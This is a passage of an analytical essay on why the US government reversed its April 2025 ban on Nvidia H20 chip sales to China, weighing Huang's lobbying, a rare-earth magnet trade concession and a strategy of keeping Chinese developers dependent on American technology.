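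Lobbying may still have mattered. In the spring of 2025, Nvidia took in $4.97 million of revenue about every fifteen minutes. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Fuels Tech's $109 Million Lobbying Surge to Woo Trump* (2026) describes the technology industry's method as a combination of record spending, visits to the White House and flattery of the president. Lobbying totals are a poor measure of the visits, because a chief executive's hour with the president costs almost nothing.

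Nvidia also gave $25 million towards the ballroom Trump is building at the White House, five times what it spent on lobbying in 2025. Huang confirmed the gift at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026. Two days earlier, he had told the House committees that the White House had asked for the money, and that he did not know who made the request but it was not Trump. The White House announced the ballroom project on 31 July 2025, more than two weeks after Nvidia received its assurance, and later asked Nvidia to contribute, so the gift cannot explain the H20 reversal. Investigators may reasonably ask about it in connection with later decisions, such as the H200 approval.

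### Did the argument decide the outcome?

Huang had access, and he probably also supplied much of the argument for the reversal. In April the government justified the restriction by citing the risk that H20s would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. By July, Lutnick's position had changed greatly from what he had said in June, and he spoke of keeping Chinese developers dependent on the American technology stack, which was close to what Huang had been saying all spring. In August, Trump called the H20 "obsolete", a cruder version of Huang's point that it was far from Nvidia's best.

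Similar wording doesn't prove that Huang persuaded officials, because Sacks was making the same case inside the White House and they may have learned it from him. They may also have chosen the argument afterwards, as the most respectable way to defend a decision they had made for trade reasons.

It is much less certain that Huang's lobbying decided the outcome. AMD received the same relief for its MI308 although Huang had been arguing for Nvidia, so the reversal was not simply a favor to one company. But AMD's relief is consistent with Huang having persuaded Trump that selling weaker chips to China was good policy, because officials would then have had no good reason to leave AMD out.

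Timing is a bigger problem for the lobbying explanation. Huang had met Trump in January, attended the dinner in April and travelled with him in May, and he had been making much the same argument in public for weeks before the July meeting, but the restriction was still in place. His lobbying had gone on for months, so it can't by itself explain why the policy changed in July. One possible explanation is that persuasion builds up slowly, and that with Sacks on his side Huang finally had enough support. Another is that the trade dispute had changed. In June, American and Chinese negotiators had agreed on a framework for restoring the supply of rare-earth magnets, and the White House had a new reason to make a concession to Beijing.

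## Was the reversal a concession for rare earths or a new strategy toward China?

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave both explanations on 15 July 2025, the day after Nvidia's announcement. He told Reuters, in a dispatch that GDN Online carried, "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets." NTD's *Nvidia's AI Chip Sales to China Tied to Rare Earths Trade Talks* (2025) reported that he again tied the chips to the magnets on CNBC, but also said that the United States wanted Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack".

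Both explanations could be true, because a government may gladly offer as a concession something it already wanted to do. But if the reversal was a concession for rare earth magnets, we would expect American negotiators to have offered it in the trade talks of May and June. If it was part of a strategy, we would expect some sign of that strategy in the administration's actions on AI chips before July.

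### Tariffs, magnets and the London talks

In April 2025 the United States and China raised tariffs on each other until the American rate reached 145% and the Chinese rate 125%. China also began to require export licenses for seven rare-earth metals and for magnets made with them. China refines almost all of the world's supply of these metals, and makers of cars, robots and weapons depend on the magnets. The Chinese license requirement covered buyers in every country. *Bessent says new U.S.-China deal is a sign of ‘de-escalation’* (Kurtenbach and Weissert, 2025) pointed out that the requirement let Beijing speed up or slow down approvals without changing any rule.

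In Geneva in May, the two governments suspended most of the new tariffs for 90 days. American officials expected shipments of the magnets to resume, but deliveries were slow, and in late May the United States retaliated with controls on chip-design software, jet engines and other goods. Negotiators met again in London on 9 and 10 June. There, China promised to speed up license applications from non-military American manufacturers, according to two people briefed on the talks and cited in *US-China trade truce leaves military-use rare earth issue unresolved* (Chen, Potkin, Freifeld and colleagues, 2025). The licenses would last only six months, and China made no promise about the specialized magnets in fighter jets and missiles.

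Lutnick said in late June that the two sides had signed the agreement. China's commerce ministry confirmed the framework on 27 June. The ministry said that the United States would lift "a series of restrictive measures" in return, but didn't list them.

The United States therefore had good reason to offer China something more that summer. Beijing could still slow magnet exports at any time, the six-month licenses would need renewing, and the tariff truce was due to expire on 12 August.

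### Was the H20 part of the London deal?

If American negotiators promised China the H20 in London, Trump had decided about a month before he met Huang on 10 July. If they did not, officials may have linked the H20 to the magnets afterward.

Officials' statements from June are strong evidence against a promise to lift the H20 controls. On 9 June, as the London talks opened, White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said that the United States would ease controls on some semiconductors in return for rare earths. He excluded the "very, very high end Nvidia stuff", and Export Compliance Daily's *US Offers to Lift Some Chip Controls* (2025) reported that this exclusion covered the H20. Hassett said that lifting those controls "would be a new thing".

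Negotiators could have gone further than Hassett expected, so Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's statements after the talks matter more. Bessent had led the American side in London, and he appeared before a Senate subcommittee on 11 June, the day after the talks ended. He told Senator Chris Van Hollen, "There is no quid pro quo in terms of chips for rare earths," according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Not Easing Chip Export Controls to Get China’s Critical Minerals* (2025). When Van Hollen also asked whether the administration planned to give China more access to advanced chips, Bessent replied that it had "done just the opposite" and cited the H20 restriction as an example.

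Lutnick was just as firm on 12 June, saying that advanced chips for China were "never on the table" (Bloomberg Law, *China Having Advanced Chips ‘Never on The Table,’ Lutnick Says*, 2025). His denial is weaker evidence than Bessent's because he was talking about America's "best stuff", and a month later he insisted that the H20 did not belong in that category.

By 15 July Bessent's account had changed. When a Bloomberg TV interviewer asked why the administration had reversed itself, he called the H20 "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London". Asked whether that made it a quid pro quo, he said it was "all part of a mosaic" (Export Compliance Daily, *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China*, 2025). Sacks backed him the same day, describing the chips as part of the overall trade negotiation.

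It is barely possible to reconcile Bessent's statements. The United States could have used the H20 restriction as pressure in both rounds of talks without agreeing to trade it for anything in particular. But in June he cited the restriction to the Senate as proof that China was not getting more chips. If he had already promised to lift it, he misled the senators. The simpler reading is that there was no promise on 11 June.

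China's commerce ministry treated the H20 decision as separate from the London agreement. Pekingnology's *U.S. greenlighted H20 chips export on its own initiative, China says* (2025) provides a full translation of the ministry's 18 July statement. The ministry said that in early July the United States had lifted the restrictions discussed in London in return for Chinese approvals of controlled exports. It then said that Washington had "now taken the initiative" to announce H20 sales. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, concluded that the London agreement covered chip-design software, ethane and aircraft engines but not the H20.

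Beijing had its own reasons to say this. It was urging Chinese companies to rely on domestic chips and would not have wanted to look as if it had bargained for an American one. If the United States had allowed H20 sales without a bargain, China also owed nothing in return. The ministry did not flatly deny that American negotiators had ever mentioned the chip, and Chen and colleagues' sources said that China's side had raised AI chips in London, apparently linking them to the military magnets. The same sources said that the two sides resolved neither matter.

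The order of events is stronger evidence that the H20 was not part of the London bargain. When the United States lifted the London restrictions in early July, Nvidia was still waiting. If the bargain had included the H20, the government would probably have released it at the same time as the design software. Nvidia got its assurance by 14 July, after Huang had been to the White House.

### A concession without a promise

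Trade may explain the reversal even if the United States made no promise in London. Trump may have allowed H20 sales in July as a gesture, to keep China exporting magnets and to improve the mood before the next round of talks and a possible summit with Xi Jinping. Dominic Chiu of the consultancy Eurasia Group said in The Edge Singapore's *Trump's u-turn on Nvidia spurs talk of grand bargain with China* that Trump was "not ideologically fixated" on export controls and would trade them for rare earths if he could.

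On 23 July, Lutnick said that the United States had offered the H20 for magnets, but he described Trump's decision more loosely, as letting China buy the chips "if things are going well" (Export Compliance Daily's *Lutnick* (2025)). That is a reward for good relations, and it doesn't require a prior agreement.

Six days later, Bessent moved back toward his June position. Asked about criticism of the H20 decision in Stockholm, where the next round of talks had just ended, he told reporters that "nothing" was "being exchanged for anything". US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that the two sides had not discussed American export controls, although Lutnick had said beforehand that they would be on the table. Greer also said of the magnets that "now we're getting them", according to International Trade Today's *Another 90-Day Truce for China as Yet Undecided* (2025). The first H20 licenses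 did not come until August, so China had not waited for the chips to arrive before releasing magnets, though a promise of chips could still have helped.

Bessent denied an exchange in June, described one in July and denied it again two weeks later. In August he said that the administration was willing to negotiate over the H20 because the chip raised no national security issue (Export Compliance Daily's *Bessent* (2025)). His statements are weak evidence of what happened. The June denial deserves the most weight because he made it before he had a reversal to defend.

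Officials also suggested in July that the April restriction had been a bargaining tool from the start, which Rhodium Group noted nobody in the administration had claimed before. The restriction probably began as a security measure and became useful to negotiators once it was in place. Officials had spent months preparing it, and on 12 June Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler denied under oath that he had approved any controls to gain leverage in trade talks. The timing offers some support for the bargaining claim, since the first notice reached Nvidia on 9 April, the day Trump raised tariffs on China to 125%.

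### The case for selling a "fourth-best" chip

Lutnick also explained the reversal by saying that the United States gains when China buys some American chips. Nvidia's customers write their software with its programming tools, CUDA. To switch to a Huawei chip, a developer has to adapt that software to Huawei's less mature tools and find the new faults, which takes more work the longer the developer has used Nvidia's system. Officials also shared Huang's worry that Huawei would take Nvidia's Chinese customers and then expand abroad. Bessent called this danger a "digital Belt and Road", after China's program of building infrastructure in other countries.

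For this strategy to work, the chip has to be good enough that Chinese companies want it. Lutnick said that the United States should stay "one step ahead of what they can build" so that Chinese companies keep buying, but should hold back its three best chips (Quartz's *Nvidia celebrated its return to China*). As Huawei improved, Washington would have to allow better chips. Rhodium calls this a "sliding scale" and contrasts it with the Biden administration's "freeze-in-place" policy, which set a fixed limit and tried to maximize the American lead.

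The strategy also requires strict controls on the machines that make chips. If Chinese factories could buy them freely, Huawei could expand its output and take the customers anyway. So the same policy can include tough measures against Huawei and gentler ones for Nvidia.

Officials disagreed on how good the H20 was. Bessent said on 15 July that the government could license it because Huawei and others "already have an equivalent chip", while Lutnick wanted to sell something better than China could make. Selling an equivalent chip would do little harm but give Chinese buyers less reason to choose it, whereas a better chip would attract them and help China's AI developers more. The administration's best answer would be that Chinese developers might prefer Nvidia's chip even if it is only equal, because their code already runs on Nvidia's software.

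### Was this the policy before July?

The reversal was partly a new strategy. On 13 May 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced it would repeal the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had issued in January to limit exports of advanced AI chips to most countries. The repeal applied the reasoning behind that week's Gulf deals to other countries.

But the Diffusion Rule was about other countries, and its repeal left the older restrictions on China in place. New guidance issued with the bureau's announcement warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break US export law, which fits a strategy of denying Huawei customers. But the guidance also warned them about letting American chips train or run Chinese AI models, which conflicts with selling China the H20, a chip that runs such models well. In May, the stated policy was to spread American chips to everyone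 except Chinese AI developers, but in July Lutnick wanted those developers to get addicted to American technology.

The April restriction is even harder to explain as part of a new strategy. Lutnick said on 23 July that the new administration had looked at the H20 and thought "that's a pretty powerful chip", but that it had since fallen to fourth place in Nvidia's range and was comparable to Huawei's best. Very little of this had changed in three months. In April Nvidia was already selling the H100, the H200 and its newer Blackwell chips, all with far more computing power than the H20. Huawei's 910C was also already known, and Kessler estimated in June that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced chips in 2025.

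Officials' descriptions of the H20 changed much faster than the chip itself. Bessent called it "a very upper-end chip" in June but placed it well down the technology stack in late July, and Sacks called it "heavily deprecated". Sacks probably believed in the strategy before July, since he had defended the Gulf sales on the same grounds. But there is no public sign that anyone in the administration applied it to China until they had to defend the reversal.

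### The critics and the replies

In a letter to Lutnick on 18 July, Moolenaar, the House China committee's chairman, challenged the weakest part of the argument (House Select Committee on the CCP (2025)). Officials kept ranking the H20 against other American chips, which he called "the wrong comparison". He said it should be compared with chips that China could get in large numbers at home. He cited Kessler's estimate of 200,000 and argued that a ban would not simply send buyers to Huawei, because Huawei could not supply them.

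The spring orders support his claim, because Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than six times as many H20s as the number of chips Kessler thought Huawei could make. Rhodium reports that other estimates of Huawei's output reach 700,000 or more, because they count parts that Huawei obtained from TSMC through front companies. Even 700,000 chips would have filled only about half the orders.

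Moolenaar, however, wanted the limit to rise as Chinese chips improved. He proposed a "floating technical benchmark" slightly above what those chips could do, which sounds much like Lutnick's idea of staying one step ahead. They disagreed mostly about how capable China's chip industry was, since Lutnick judged it by Huawei's best chip and Moolenaar by how many of those chips Huawei could make.

He also used the technology-stack argument against the sales. DeepSeek gives its models away, he argued, and if it runs them on H20s, the rest of the world may come to depend on Chinese AI that American chips helped to build. Washington would then lose its hold on the models even though it kept its hold on the hardware. Four days after the letter, he said in a speech that he understood the reasons for lifting the ban, but that it was a matter of "when, not if" the chips would reach a Chinese military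 supercomputer (Pan (2025), in *White House Adviser Defends Nvidia Chip Sales to China Amid Bipartisan Skepticism*).

Democrats mostly attacked the bargaining. Raja Krishnamoorthi and Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrats on the China and foreign affairs committees, wrote to Lutnick on 27 July that the law provides for export controls to protect national security and foreign policy, not to win trade concessions (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2025). They argued that the administration had misled the public either in April, when it called the H20 dangerous, or in July, when it said that China already had an equivalent chip. They also cited the New York Times account that Trump decided during his meeting with Huang. That account is hard to reconcile with their main complaint, because negotiators could hardly have traded the chip away in June if Trump did not decide until that meeting.

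Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, wrote that China had tried for more than 40 years to make American security controls negotiable and had "finally succeeded". He expected allies to ask why they should restrict their own sales of chipmaking equipment if Washington was willing to trade away its controls.

Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, and other former officials called the H20 "a potent accelerator of China's frontier AI capabilities, not an outdated AI chip" in a letter of 28 July published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025). They expected China's military to use the chips because the government requires civilian companies to share technology with it. Pottinger told Congress in January 2026 that it was a "fantasy" to think chip sales would discourage Huawei and other Chinese competitors from trying to catch up (BusinessWorld's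 *Trump's greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers*). Senator Elizabeth Warren was still pressing the issue at Huang's Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, asking "why our government let him do that" (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

The Commerce Department replied to the July critics that the Biden administration had let the H20 flow "freely into China" and that Trump's was the first to require a license (The National (2025)). That is true, but it defends the April decision, not the reversal. Sacks defended the reversal itself, saying, "We don't want to create demand for Huawei." Hassett argued on 30 July that if China was not buying American chips, it would invent its own and might end up setting the world standard.

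Simeon Bochev, who runs a company that trades computing power, cited 4G as a precedent in Fox Business' *Nvidia's chips to China*. He said the United States refused to share its 4G networks with China, and China responded by developing the 5G technology that now dominates. Jack Burnham of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, expected China to develop its own technology anyway and to use American chips only until Chinese ones became more cost-effective.

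### What China's reluctance implies

Burnham's forecast was, if anything, too favorable to the strategy. In mid-July, Reuters reported that Chinese companies were scrambling to order H20s, but within weeks their government was discouraging them, and Nvidia's licensed sales came to about $60 million. The strategy's supporters were not the only ones who misjudged whether Chinese companies would buy the chips. Ray Wang of the research firm Futurum Group did not believe that official guidance would stop companies from buying chips they badly needed (Gordon (2025), in *U.S.-China chip war*), and Rhodium thought that Nvidia would have no trouble finding buyers in the near term.

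Rhodium was right about the longer-term problem. Chinese companies had just seen Washington cut off a chip overnight, so they had reason to develop an alternative even while they bought the H20. The sliding scale also gave Beijing an incentive to improve Chinese chips, because each improvement would push the United States to release better ones. Beijing also had ways to keep the H20 out, such as energy-efficiency rules from 2024 that technically barred new installations of the chip, although the government had not enforced them.

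American officials further weakened the strategy of making Chinese customers dependent by explaining it in public and describing it as addiction. Geopolitechs' *China’s Mixed Reactions to the H20 Ban Lift* reports that remarks by Lutnick, Bessent and Sacks spread on Chinese social media, where readers took them as an admission that Washington was selling a downgraded chip to hold Huawei back.

The H20's poor sales show that the strategy did not work with that chip, but not whether officials believed in it in July. Sacks's later remarks suggest that he did. In December 2025, when China seemed to be turning away the more powerful H200, he said "They're rejecting our chips" and sounded unsure that the approach would succeed (Bloomberg Government's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025)). He would have had little reason to be disappointed if he had used the argument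 only as cover for a trade deal.

China's reluctance over the H20 is evidence mainly against one version of the trade explanation, in which China asked for the chip and offered magnets in return. A government that had bargained for the chip would be unlikely to start warning companies off it within weeks. Beijing may still have welcomed the end of the restriction as a precedent, since it wanted Washington to loosen other controls and said so in the statement of 18 July. The reluctance also does not rule out an American gesture, because in July officials in Washington still thought they were offering China something it wanted.
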